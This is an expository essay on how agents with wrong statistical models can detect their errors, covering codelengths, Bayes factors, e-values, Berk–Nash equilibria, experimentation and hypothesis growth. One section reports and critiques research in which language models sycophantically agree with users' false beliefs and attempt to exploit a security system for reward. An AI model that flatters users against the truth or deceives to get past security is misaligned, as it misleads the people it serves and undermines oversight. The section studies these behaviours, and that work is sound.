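If the good classifier's errors were independent noise, as the model assumes, a saving of $0.02n$ bits would be extremely unlikely by the no-hypercompression inequality. The saving is possible because the errors are not pure noise. Whenever all the bad classifiers agree, the example is almost certainly easy and they are right, but no hypothesis uses this fact. The short code is therefore evidence that the good classifier's noise model is wrong, but MDL treats it as evidence for the lucky classifier.

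Adding mixtures of classifiers to the hypothesis space doesn't reliably help. In another of their examples, three classifiers are each wrong a third of the time, and the mixture with the smallest KL divergence from the truth is wrong half the time. A different penalty does work. For a classifier with prior probability $P(c)$, it adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(c)) + \ln n}{2n}}$$

to the observed error rate. The lucky classifier's penalty is then about 0.49, which is more than the good classifier's error rate of 0.2, and Grünwald and Langford prove that the method approaches the best error rate on any problem of this type.

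Grünwald and Langford agree that their example is unlikely to occur in practice. It also requires a very rich set of classifiers, since with a finite set the failure eventually ends. But the modelling assumptions are ordinary. When they described the classifiers to three Bayesians and asked how they would proceed, all three chose the same noise model.

### Switching to a wider class sooner

Codelengths can also be slow to favour a wider class that is already on the list. van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this the catch-up phenomenon. Suppose a simple model loses 1 bit per observation. A complex one loses 1.5 bits for the first 100 observations, while it is learning, and 0.9 bits after that. The complex model is 50 bits behind by observation 100, and it needs another 500 observations to catch up. Bayes' rule favours the simple model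 until then, although the complex one has predicted better since observation 100.

Their switch distribution adds the hypothesis that the simple model is better at first and the complex one is better from observation $i$ onwards:

$$P_{\mathrm{switch}}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i(i+1)}\, P_0(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\, P_1(x_i,\dots,x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The complex model $P_1$ learns from all the data, including the part that the simple model $P_0$ predicts. In the example, specifying a switch at observation 101 takes $\log_2(101 \times 102)$, or 13.3 bits. Switching saves 0.1 bits per observation, so it offsets those bits after about 134 observations instead of 500.

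The limit on log-loss holds for every data sequence, so it doesn't depend on either model being true. If one of them contains the truth, the switch distribution also settles on that model eventually, and it predicts almost as well as methods designed only for prediction. However, the switch distribution doesn't solve the problem of lucky classifiers, and the agent can't switch to the complex model until it has thought of it.

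## Where the three approaches agree and where they conflict

For a single, fully specified model, Bayes factors, betting scores and codelengths all give the same answer. In the earlier betting example, the fair coin gave ten alternating flips a probability of 1/1,024, and a rival that lets each flip depend on the one before gave them 1/60. The Bayes factor against the fair coin is therefore 1,024/60, or about 17. A bettor who multiplies its wealth at each flip by the rival's probability divided by the fair coin's ends up with 17 times its starting money. The rival's code is 4.1 bits shorter, and $2^{4.1}$ is about 17. In general, if $P$ is the tested model, $Q$ the rival and $L$ the codelength,

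$$\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} = W(x) = 2^{L_P(x) - L_Q(x)}$$

where $W(x)$ is the bettor's final wealth.

This covers every fair bet, including bets by someone with no rival to $P$ in mind. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) gives a short proof. Suppose a bet costs one unit and pays $W(x)$ when the outcome is $x$. If the bet is exactly fair under $P$, its expected payoff is one unit, so $\sum_x W(x)P(x) = 1$. The products $W(x)P(x)$ are never negative, so they form a probability distribution $Q$, and the bettor's wealth after the bet is $W(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$.

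### Testing a whole family

The approaches can disagree when the agent tests a family of hypotheses, such as all coins with independent flips. Computing the ratio requires a single probability for the data under the whole family, and there are several ways to choose it. For the ten alternating flips, averaging over the biases with a uniform prior gives 1/2,772, so the Bayes factor is 46. Universal inference uses the coin that best fits the observed flips, which is the fair one, so the score is still 17.

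The Bayes factor limits false alarms only on average over the prior, not for each bias separately. It reaches 20 in favor of the earlier rival that predicts only heads if the first 19 flips are all heads. This has a probability of 1/20 if someone draws the coin's bias from the uniform prior, but 38% if the coin lands heads 95% of the time. An agent that doubts its own assumptions therefore has little reason to rely on a guarantee that assumes its prior is right.

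For a given rival, essentially only one prior on the tested family turns the Bayes factor into an e-value for every member. Giuffrida, Garlaschelli and Grünwald (2025), in *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values*, show how to get a valid score without finding that prior. For the coin, their method makes the family's forecast of the number of heads match the rival's. The rival gives five heads in ten flips a probability of 1/6. The method splits this equally among the 252 sequences with five heads, so each gets 1/1,512 and the score is 25. The expected score is 1 for every bias, but only if the agent decided beforehand to look at flip 10.

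The same choice arises for codes. Giuffrida and colleagues point out that a saving in bits has a definite statistical significance only if the code for the tested family is chosen so that the saving is the logarithm of an e-value.

The NML code depends on the planned amount of data, so it causes problems even against a single model if the agent keeps checking the result as data arrive. Suppose a bettor tests a fair coin and recomputes the NML probability of the whole sequence after each flip. After one head and one tail, that probability is 0.1 and the bettor's wealth is 0.400. The wealth then rises to 0.410 whether the third flip is heads or tails. A fair bet cannot gain on both outcomes, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. Polson and colleagues therefore conclude that NML criteria should not serve directly as sequential evidence. NML remains a legitimate rival when the amount of data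 is fixed in advance, which is how Giuffrida and colleagues use it.

Leaving out the normalisation is worse. Polson and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of up to 500 fair coin flips, stopping each run as soon as the score reached 20, which counted as a false alarm. False alarms occurred in 4.2% of runs when the fair coin was compared with a rival that had a fixed bias of 65%, but in 22.5% when the score was the probability of the flips under the coin that best fitted them, divided by their probability under the fair coin.

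### Lindley's paradox

A p-value and a Bayes factor can support opposite conclusions from the same data. The statistician Dennis Lindley described this conflict in 1957, though Harold Jeffreys had pointed out the underlying facts in 1939.

Suppose a coin lands heads 501,000 times in a million flips. A fair coin would land at least this far from an even split, in either direction, with probability about 0.046, so a test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair. An alternative model with a uniform prior over biases makes every possible number of heads equally likely, so the probability of exactly 501,000 heads is 1/1,000,001. Under the fair-coin model, that probability is about 1/9,260. The Bayes factor therefore favours the fair coin by about 108 to 1.

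Codelengths make the reason easier to see. The best coin in hindsight has a bias of 50.1%, and its code is 2.9 bits shorter than the fair coin's. But the bias wasn't known in advance, and spreading the rival model's prior over all biases adds 9.6 bits. The rival's code is therefore 6.8 bits longer than the fair coin's, which gives a Bayes factor of about 108 in favor of the fair coin ($2^{6.8}$, with the exponent unrounded). *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls this penalty the Ockham factor and warns that it can be large and arbitrary. If the prior had covered only biases between 49.8% and 50.2%, the Bayes factor would have been about 2.3 to 1 against the fair coin.

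Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) explains that the p-value uses only the probabilities of results under a fair coin, including more extreme results that didn't occur. The p-value measures how unusual such a large gap would be if the coin were fair, while the Bayes factor measures whether assuming a fair coin predicted the actual flips better than starting with no idea of the bias.

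The 108 to 1 ratio shows only that the agent's model did better than one vague rival, not that it is right. The p-value doesn't show that the error matters. Even if the true bias is 50.1%, an agent that keeps forecasting 50% loses only about 2.9 bits per million flips.

The conflict also doesn't last if the coin is biased. Robert points out that the gap between the observed number of heads and the number expected from a fair coin then keeps growing, measured in standard deviations, so both methods eventually reject the fair-coin hypothesis. With a true bias of 50.1%, ten million flips should produce about 5,010,000 heads, which gives a Bayes factor of about 190,000 to 1 against a fair coin. If the coin is fair, the Bayes factor tends to favour that hypothesis more strongly as the number of flips grows, while a 5% test still rejects it 5% of the time at any planned sample size.

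A Bayesian therefore demands a larger gap as data accumulate, as *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes. The Bayes factor starts to favor the uniform rival over the fair coin at about 2 standard deviations after 100 flips, but only at about 3.7 after a million. An alarm that the agent can check at any time needs a larger gap still. For a million flips, a planned 5% test rejects the fair coin at about 500,980 heads, while the uniform rival's betting score reaches 20 at about 502,200. The higher threshold reduces the test's power, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) lists as a drawback of testing at any time.

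### Remembering the strongest evidence

Bayes factors and p-values also differ when evidence against a model later fades. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) shows that a bettor's current wealth is a Bayes factor against the tested model, while one divided by the bettor's highest wealth so far is a valid p-value, by Ville's inequality.

They simulated 10,000 flips of a coin that lands heads about 63% of the time, and compared the hypothesis that the coin is fair with the hypothesis that it lands heads 75% of the time. Both were wrong by about the same amount. The Bayes factor against the fair coin rose to $7.3 \times 10^{15}$, later fell to around $10^{-15}$, and ended at 2.2. The final value is almost no evidence either way, but the peak was enough to reject the fair coin, and the low point was enough to reject the 75% coin.

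The agent with two wrong hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 25% of the time or 75% of the time, can use the same idea. If the 25% hypothesis is true, the chance that heads will ever lead tails by three is 1/27. If the 75% hypothesis is true, the chance that tails will ever lead heads by three is also 1/27. The real coin is fair, so both leads will eventually occur. An agent that remembers both can then reject its entire hypothesis space at the 5% level, even though it has no third hypothesis. Its posterior can't reveal that both hypotheses are wrong, because the posterior depends only on the current difference between the number of heads and tails.

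According to Shafer and colleagues, an agent may collect data until it has disproved a hypothesis, but may not treat the disproof as proof of the alternative unless it knows that the model is correct.

### The methods side by side

The frequentist approach has two columns because p-values and e-values have different guarantees. The last row follows from the usual penalty for learning a parameter.

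| | Bayes factor | P-value | E-value (universal inference) | Codelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the agent name a rival? | Yes, with a prior | No, but it must choose a statistic | Yes, a forecaster, though it need not believe it | Yes, a second code |
| Guarantee when testing a family | At most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, averaged over the prior | At most a 5% chance of falling to 0.05 or below, for every member | At most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, for every member | Depends on the code used for the family |
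| May it look at any time? | Yes, with that averaged guarantee | No, in general | Yes | Yes with sequential or mixture codes, no with NML |
| What must it compute? | Averages over both sets of hypotheses | How the statistic varies under the model | The best-fitting member, again and again | Both codelengths |
| Cost of one more parameter in the rival | Divides the factor by roughly $\sqrt n$ | None | Divides the score by roughly $\sqrt n$ | About $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ bits |

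*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) makes a broader comparison, rating p-values, likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and e-values on 21 criteria for a measure of evidence, most of them from earlier statisticians and philosophers. P-values limit false alarms, but not when the amount of data depends on the results. Bayes factors with a subjective prior keep their meaning no matter when the researcher stops collecting data, but they generally don't limit false alarms for every member of a family. Among measures that can test a family, e-values satisfied the most criteria.

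Chugg and colleagues caution that the criteria aren't all equally important. Two of the three researchers have also done much to develop e-values, so it's unsurprising that their list includes things e-values do well. The main weakness they acknowledge in e-values is that analysts who bet differently can report different evidence from the same data. A bet that never changes the bettor's wealth is also a valid e-value, even though it can't detect anything.

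The problem with p-values is serious for an acting agent. In an example by Chugg and colleagues, researchers plan a trial with 50 patients and get a p-value of 0.1. Their manager had been ready to pay for 30 more patients, but stops the trial on hearing the result. If a slightly better result would have led to a larger trial, the p-value is invalid, even though nobody added a patient. An agent that decides after every step whether to gather more data is always in this position, and often can't say what it would have done with different data.

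### Every test looks in some direction

Chugg and colleagues say that p-values and e-values can provide evidence against a model without comparing it with a second hypothesis. One of their examples uses an ordinary file compressor to test random number generators. The compressor implies a rival distribution, but nobody has to believe that the numbers came from it.

So an agent can detect an error without a theory of what is true, but it can't do so without favouring some kinds of error over others. Suppose it tests a fair coin with $n$ flips. All $2^n$ sequences are equally probable, and a fair bet must satisfy

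$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x W(x) = 1$$

The bettor's average wealth over all sequences is 1, so if it gains on some it must lose on others. Similarly, a 5% test can reject at most 5% of the sequences. The fair coin's probabilities are no basis for choosing one such set over another. An agent that counts heads chooses sequences with too many or too few heads, while one that counts switches chooses sequences that alternate too much or too little.

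In the million-flip example, the payoff depends heavily on the direction of the bet. Suppose three bettors each choose a fair bet in advance. The first bets everything, at 20 to 1, that the number of heads will be at least 980 away from an even split, and finishes with 20 units. The second bets as if the bias were 50.1% and finishes with 7.4. The third uses the uniform prior and finishes with less than 0.01. The first bet implies the strangest rival hypothesis, a coin that behaves like a fair one except that its final count is never close to even.

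A rival can also fail if it differs from the model in the right direction but by too much. Polson and colleagues tested a fair coin against a rival with a bias of 80% when the true bias was 55%. The rival was further from the truth than the fair coin, so the bettor lost about 14% of its wealth per flip, and none of 500 runs raised an alarm within 300 flips. With a rival that averaged over all biases, the bettor's wealth would typically reach 20 after about 1,300 flips.

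*On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) argues that a bettor may change direction at any time, provided that it places each bet before seeing the result and risks only the money it has left. An agent that notices after ten flips that a coin has been alternating can therefore start betting on alternation at flip 11, but it can't count the first ten flips as evidence, because it got the idea from them.

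## Errors that the agent's own actions hide

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, unlike someone betting on coin flips, who sees every flip whatever they bet. If the agent's model is wrong about an action it never takes, its data contain no evidence of the error, so no test of those data can find it.

### Two options

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between options A and B, each of which pays either one unit or nothing. Under all its hypotheses, A pays half the time, which is correct. Its hypotheses put B's chance of paying at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and the agent considers these four values equally likely, but B would actually pay 90% of the time. The agent tries to earn as much as it can, so it always chooses A and earns 0.4 units less per choice, on average, than it would with B.

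The agent's model passes every test described so far. Its posterior never moves, because all four hypotheses give A's payments the same probability. Its log-loss is one bit per choice, exactly as the agent expects. Predictive checks find about the right number of payments and of switches between paying and not paying. Because the model's odds on A are correct, a bettor can't expect to profit, and no code would save bits on average. Even if someone gave the agent the true model as a rival, the Bayes factor between the two would always be exactly 1.

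The alternating coin was easier because the pattern was in the data, and counting switches would reveal it. Here the agent has to try B, though only briefly. It can test its model with a bet that multiplies the bettor's wealth by 2.25 if B pays and by 1/6 if it doesn't. The bet is fair if B pays 40% of the time and worse than fair if B pays less often, so it is a valid test of all four hypotheses. Four payments in a row would raise the wealth from 1 to 25.6, enough to trigger an alarm at the 5% level.

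Without such a test, trying B wouldn't help, because the posterior would concentrate on 40%, the hypothesis closest to the truth, and the agent would go back to A.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general definition of this kind of trap. The name combines Berk's theorem about incorrect models with John Nash's equilibrium from game theory. For a single agent, the definition has three parts:

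1. The agent's actions produce its data. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the share of the time that it takes action $x$.
2. The data determine which hypotheses fit best. These are the ones that minimise the KL divergence from the truth, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

$$K(\sigma, h) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^*(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P_h(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

3. The best-fitting hypotheses justify the actions. There is a way of spreading belief over them that makes every action the agent takes an optimal one.

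In the two-option example, $\sigma(B)$ is zero, so errors about B have no weight. All four hypotheses have a $K$ of zero, and A is the better choice under all of them. Always choosing A is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, because the agent correctly predicts the results of everything it does.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of a Bayesian agent of this kind settles down, it settles into a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The agent may still be wrong about things it sees regularly. In one of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Buyers take an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, with a standard deviation of 1, so the low price brings in an average of 68 and the high price 20. The seller believes that average sales are $a - b \times \text{price}$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The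 true values, 42 and 4, are outside these ranges.

If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, which would bring in 100, so the seller raises the price. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts that the low price would bring in more. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one. It then expects to sell 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, which bring in the same amount, so it has no reason to stop charging 10 now and then.

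This seller keeps experimenting and never learns the truth, but its error is visible in its sales data. When it charges 10, sales average 4.7 standard deviations below its forecast, which a predictive check would detect almost immediately. So an agent in a Berk–Nash equilibrium can often discover its error by testing its model, unless the equilibrium is self-confirming.

### Which errors last

Wrong models come from biases such as overconfidence, but also from deliberate simplification when the true environment is too complex to represent (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026). A designer may therefore give an agent a wrong model on purpose, so it matters which errors would persist if the agent encountered a better one.

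*Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) describes a population in which each generation learns from the actions and results of the one before. Models spread when they lead to actions with higher payoffs. Occasionally a few agents adopt a broader model, but they never dislodge a self-confirming equilibrium, because the broader model can't explain the existing data any better. In the two-option example, agents whose broader model allows for B paying 90% of the time have no evidence that it does.

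Errors about actions that the agents do take are less likely to last. The newcomers' model may fit better and lead them to a better action, so they multiply. Even if the newcomers earn no more than the others, they may try something different, and agents with the old model may learn from the results that they could do better. But a model that fits better can still lead to a worse action. For example, agents who drop one false assumption but keep another may overshoot the best choice.

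Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that a closed group is more likely to stay wrong if its members all have the same preferences, because members with different preferences would act differently and so produce more varied data. By the same reasoning, a thousand copies of one AI agent could make the same choices and learn little more about untried actions than a single copy would.

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a single agent that plans with one model and keeps a rival model as an alternative. The agent switches to the rival if the Bayes factor in the rival's favour rises above a threshold $\alpha$, and switches back if the factor falls below $1/\alpha$.

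Ba illustrates the results with an artist who chooses an effort level of 0, 1 or 2. Effort $a$ costs $a(a + 0.5)$, and average sales are $(a + \text{talent}) \times \text{demand}$. The artist's talent is 1 and demand is 2, so the best effort is 1. The artist has a fixed belief about talent and estimates demand from sales.

An artist's sales equal (effort + talent) × demand, where talent is 1 and demand is 2. The artist is overconfident and believes that talent is 2. Sales are lower than expected, so the artist concludes that demand is low and makes less effort. This lowers the estimate of demand further, until the artist makes no effort and believes that demand is 1. The artist then expects sales of $(0+2) \times 1 = 2$, which exactly matches actual sales of $(0+1) \times 2 = 2$, so the results no longer show that the model is wrong.

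An underconfident artist believes that their talent is 0. With an effort of 1, sales average 4, which suggests to the artist that demand is 4 and that more effort would be worthwhile. With an effort of 2, sales average 6, which suggests that demand is only 3 and that less effort would be better. The artist alternates between the two levels of effort, and no single value of demand explains both results. The evidence for a correct rival model will eventually exceed any threshold.

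Ba proves that a false model has some chance of lasting forever against every possible rival, including the truth, if two conditions hold. The model must have a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent can settle into, and the prior must give the beliefs that support this equilibrium a probability above $1/\alpha$. To see why the second condition helps, suppose the rival is the truth and the overconfident artist gives a demand of 1 a prior probability of $w$. As long as the artist makes no effort, this hypothesis predicts sales as well as the truth does, so the whole model gives the data at least $w$ times their true probability. The Bayes factor in favour of the truth is then at most $1/w$. With a threshold of $\alpha = 20$, a prior probability above 5% keeps the Bayes factor below the threshold.

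A lower threshold makes it easier to abandon a false model, but also easier to abandon a true one after some bad luck. A simple false model can even be more likely to last than a correct one, because a correct model with many parameters may spread its prior more thinly. Ba's *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, includes a case much like the two options, in which extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market and never learn that they are wrong, while extremely optimistic ones trade and gradually find out.

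### Sycophancy and deception in language models

Xu and colleagues apply this theory to language models that agree with users who are wrong. In their model, an agent can agree with the user or correct them, and either response may earn a reward. The agent assumes that if agreeing earns a reward with probability $\theta$, correcting does so with probability $1-\theta$. The agent therefore can't represent a case in which both responses usually earn a reward.

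Suppose agreeing is rewarded 60% of the time and correcting would be rewarded 90% of the time, but the agent assumes the two probabilities add up to 100%. An agent that always agrees correctly estimates that agreeing is rewarded 60% of the time, wrongly concludes that correcting would be rewarded only 40% of the time, and so keeps agreeing. An agent that started by correcting would also continue, because it would conclude that agreeing is rewarded just 10% of the time. If both responses are rewarded less than half the time, the agent always expects the other one to be better and keeps switching. Correcting, the honest response, is the only lasting behaviour when it is rewarded more than half the time and agreeing is rewarded less than half the time. An agent that knew both probabilities would correct whenever correcting was rewarded more often.

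The researchers tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. A user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree. They varied the two reward probabilities over a 10 by 10 grid, with ten runs of 50 steps for each combination. The models' weights didn't change, but each prompt listed the last ten choices and rewards.

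The results broadly matched the theory. When only honesty usually earned a reward, the typical rate of agreement was near zero, and when only agreement did, it was close to 100%. When both usually earned a reward, the rate varied widely between runs. The models switched most often when neither usually earned one.

Xu and colleagues write that their evidence "definitively rules out standard equilibrium models", but they compare the models with an agent that knows the reward probabilities from the start. The models had to learn them from ten examples at a time. An agent that estimated the two rewards separately, and guessed 50% for any response missing from its last ten steps, would tend to stick with a response that pays more than half the time and abandon one that pays less, much as the models did. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models assume a trade-off between honesty and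 agreement.

In their second experiment, on deception, honesty always earned 10 points, while trying to exploit a security system earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if security caught the agent. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the risk of capture is below 45%. The researchers varied the true risk from 0 to 100% and gave the models one of three system prompts. With an overconfident prompt, the models attempted the exploit nearly 100% of the time, even when capture was certain. With a pessimistic prompt, they almost never did, even when there was no risk. With a prompt that limited their estimate of the risk to between 10% and 60%, they attempted it less as the true risk rose, but often didn't stop entirely above 45%.

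Xu and colleagues conclude from this that safety depends on an agent's priors and not on the real risks. But in the overconfident prompt, they told the models that the risk was below 10% and that the models rarely updated this estimate, "even after failures". In the pessimistic prompt, they told the models that safety was their highest priority, which concerns goals as well as beliefs. The experiment mainly shows that the models followed instructions, so it is weak evidence about what a model would do with a false belief of its own.

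The theory also distinguishes the two kinds of misconduct. An agent that always agrees sees nothing unexpected, while an overconfident deceiver sees far more failures than its model predicts. If the true risk of failure is 60% and the model allows at most 10%, a well-chosen bet against the model would typically raise an alarm at the 5% level after about four attempts. The deceiver stays "locked in" only if it never tests its model or if it ignores the result.

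### Experiments

An agent can look for hidden errors by taking actions that its model doesn't recommend. A common way to choose them is by expected information gain, the average amount by which the result would change the agent's beliefs:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(h \mid x, y) \,\|\, P(h)\big)$$

In the two-option example, trying A has an expected information gain of zero because all the hypotheses make the same predictions about it. Trying B has an expected gain of about 0.05 bits, so an agent seeking information would try B and could soon find its error.

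This works only because the hypotheses disagree about B. If they all gave B a 40% chance of paying, the expected gain from trying it would be zero, even though the result would probably surprise the agent. Expected information gain measures disagreement among the hypotheses, so the agent can't use it to find an error that they all share. It also shrinks as the agent learns, even if the forecast stays wrong. With the original four hypotheses, repeated tries of B would concentrate the posterior on 40% and bring the expected gain close to zero.

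Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, try to make the choice of experiments less dependent on the model. They treat the choice as a game against an adversary who can change how the world behaves, within limits, and they pick the experiment that does best in the worst case. This should help with errors within those limits.

A cruder method is to try every action occasionally, whatever the model predicts. If the agent chose B 1% of the time and used the bet described earlier, the alarm would typically come after about 550 choices. The agent would expect to lose about 1.4 units in total by trying B those five or six times. But a robot with thousands of possible actions in thousands of situations can't try them all, and some errors appear only after a long sequence of unusual actions.

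Rival models can narrow the search. If a rival gave B a 90% chance of paying, the agent would try B the first time it planned with that model, and it would learn from the result even if it didn't believe the model. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea, in which several models take turns guiding exploration and the agent checks them against the same data. But the agent still needs a source of rival models. Murphy's Model Discovery Agent looks for new hypotheses when its predictions fail, which never happens in the two-option example.

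Some experiments can't be undone. If each of B's failures to pay also destroyed the robot, the robot would have only a 66% chance of surviving the four tries that could raise the alarm. The robot also can't rely on its model to identify safe experiments, because the model may be most wrong about actions the robot has never taken. A simulator built from the same model would repeat its mistakes.

Sometimes it is better for the agent not to find out that its model is wrong. In Xu and colleagues' second model, an honest agent can learn the true risk of deception only by deceiving someone, and an agent that overestimates this risk does less harm than one that checks. When an agent needs to know about a dangerous action, it can look for records of others who have taken it, or ask for help.

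## Adding hypotheses the agent did not start with

An agent whose model keeps failing needs a new hypothesis, and Bayes' rule can't supply one. The agent could avoid this problem by starting with a hypothesis space wide enough to contain the truth, whatever that is. Theorists have designed such spaces, but no computer can use them exactly. A practical agent therefore has to add hypotheses as it goes, and decide how strongly to believe one that it got from the data it is trying to explain.

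### Starting with every program

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a forecaster that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter ones. If $\ell(h)$ is the length of program $h$ in bits, the overall forecast is

$$P(x) = \sum_h 2^{-\ell(h)}\,P(x \mid h)$$

AIXI uses the same kind of prior to choose actions. As with any Bayesian forecast, the prior weight of $h$ limits the total log-loss to at most $\ell(h)$ bits more than that of $h$. If a program that prints alternating flips is 20 bits long, the forecaster's total log-loss on the alternating coin is at most 20 bits, however many flips it sees. Each time it gives the actual result a probability of 1/2 or less, its log-loss grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most 20 times.

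No program can make these forecasts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the underlying argument in 1963. For any program that forecasts coin flips, a second program can run the forecaster, find the outcome it gives the lower probability, and print that outcome. The forecaster then loses at least one bit on every flip. A Bayesian forecaster that gave the second program any positive prior weight would keep its total loss below a fixed limit. So every Bayesian forecaster that runs on a computer leaves some computable sequence out of its hypothesis space.

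Solomonoff's forecaster is exempt from the argument only because it isn't a program. A computer can approximate it by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but can't compute how close the approximation is. The guarantee also depends on the programming language. If a change of language adds 10,000 bits to the program for alternating flips, the forecaster might make thousands of errors before it learned to expect alternation. The forecaster shares AIXI's problem with worlds that contain agents like itself.

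### Agents that predict each other

Game theorists have a similar difficulty. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing strategy, if each player's prior contains a grain of truth and each plays the best response to its beliefs. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives nonzero probability to the other players' actual strategies. The difficulty is finding a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

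In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The example starts with the set of all strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property because the best response may then lie outside the set. The players also can't consider every possible strategy, since there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many.

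Leike and colleagues' solution uses a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for programs. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, prints 1 with probability above $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

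The oracle's random answers defeat Putnam's contrary program. This program asks the oracle whether it will print 1 with a probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's rules. A forecaster can then assign the right probability to the program's output.

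The hypothesis space consists of every environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce. It includes the agent's own overall forecast. It also includes worlds that contain other Bayesian agents of the same kind, because such agents can choose their best action by asking the oracle which action has the higher expected reward. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which ordinary Bayesians know what game they are playing. They supply a solution and extend the oracle to programs that can print more than two symbols.

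However, no program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that one is limit-computable, meaning that for each question, a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the correct answer. At stage $k$, their program has tentative answers to the first $k$ questions, to a precision of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks for contradictions. If it can't extend its answers to the next stage without one, it changes an earlier answer. It revises each answer only finitely many times, but an agent using it can't tell which revision is the last, so an agent that has to act now may rely on a wrong answer. The agents must also all use the same oracle, and agents from different developers might not.

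Even with a grain of truth, such agents can play badly if they don't know the game. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents playing this game, the first of which keeps showing heads, heads, tails. The second, which wins when the sides differ, always shows heads, so it wins only a third of the rounds. It could win every round by showing tails, tails, heads, but its prior makes it nearly certain that changing its policy would bring zero reward forever, so it never tries.

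Thompson sampling solves this problem. Each agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then draws again. The random draws make the agents explore enough to converge to an approximate equilibrium in any computable game. The agents still don't learn what would have happened in situations they never reach.

### Making room for a new hypothesis

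An agent that runs on a real computer will sometimes need to add a hypothesis, and it has to take the probability from somewhere. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, propose a rule that keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(h_1)}{P_{\text{after}}(h_2)} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(h_1)}{P_{\text{before}}(h_2)}$$

When evidence rules out some hypotheses, Bayes' rule scales up the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism covers the case where an agent adds hypotheses, and it scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. Karni and Vierø derive it from assumptions about how a person's choices before a discovery should relate to their choices afterwards.

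After 55 heads in 100 flips, the agent with two wrong coin hypotheses favours the 75% coin over the 25% coin by 59,000 to 1. If it now gives a fair coin a probability of 40%, the other two share the remaining 60% in the same ratio, because adding the fair coin doesn't change how well they predicted the flips. But the rule doesn't determine what probability the fair coin should get.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner enter a friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late. The obvious conclusion is that the two are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone else suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party. This possibility hadn't occurred to the observer, and it makes friendship more probable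 relative to an affair.

Suppose the observer thought there was a 20% chance of such an evening if the two were having an affair, and a 1% chance if they were friends. The sighting then favoured an affair over friendship by 20 to 1. But good friends might well plan a party, so the chance under friendship should have been perhaps 5%, and the sighting favours an affair by only 4 to 1.

The ratio changes because "good friends" covers many detailed stories with different predictions, and the observer had overlooked one of them. If every hypothesis assigns a definite probability to all possible data, as the hypothesis that a coin has a particular bias does, adding a new hypothesis doesn't change the old likelihoods and the rule is safe to use. An agent whose hypotheses leave details open may have to recalculate their likelihoods when it adds a new one.

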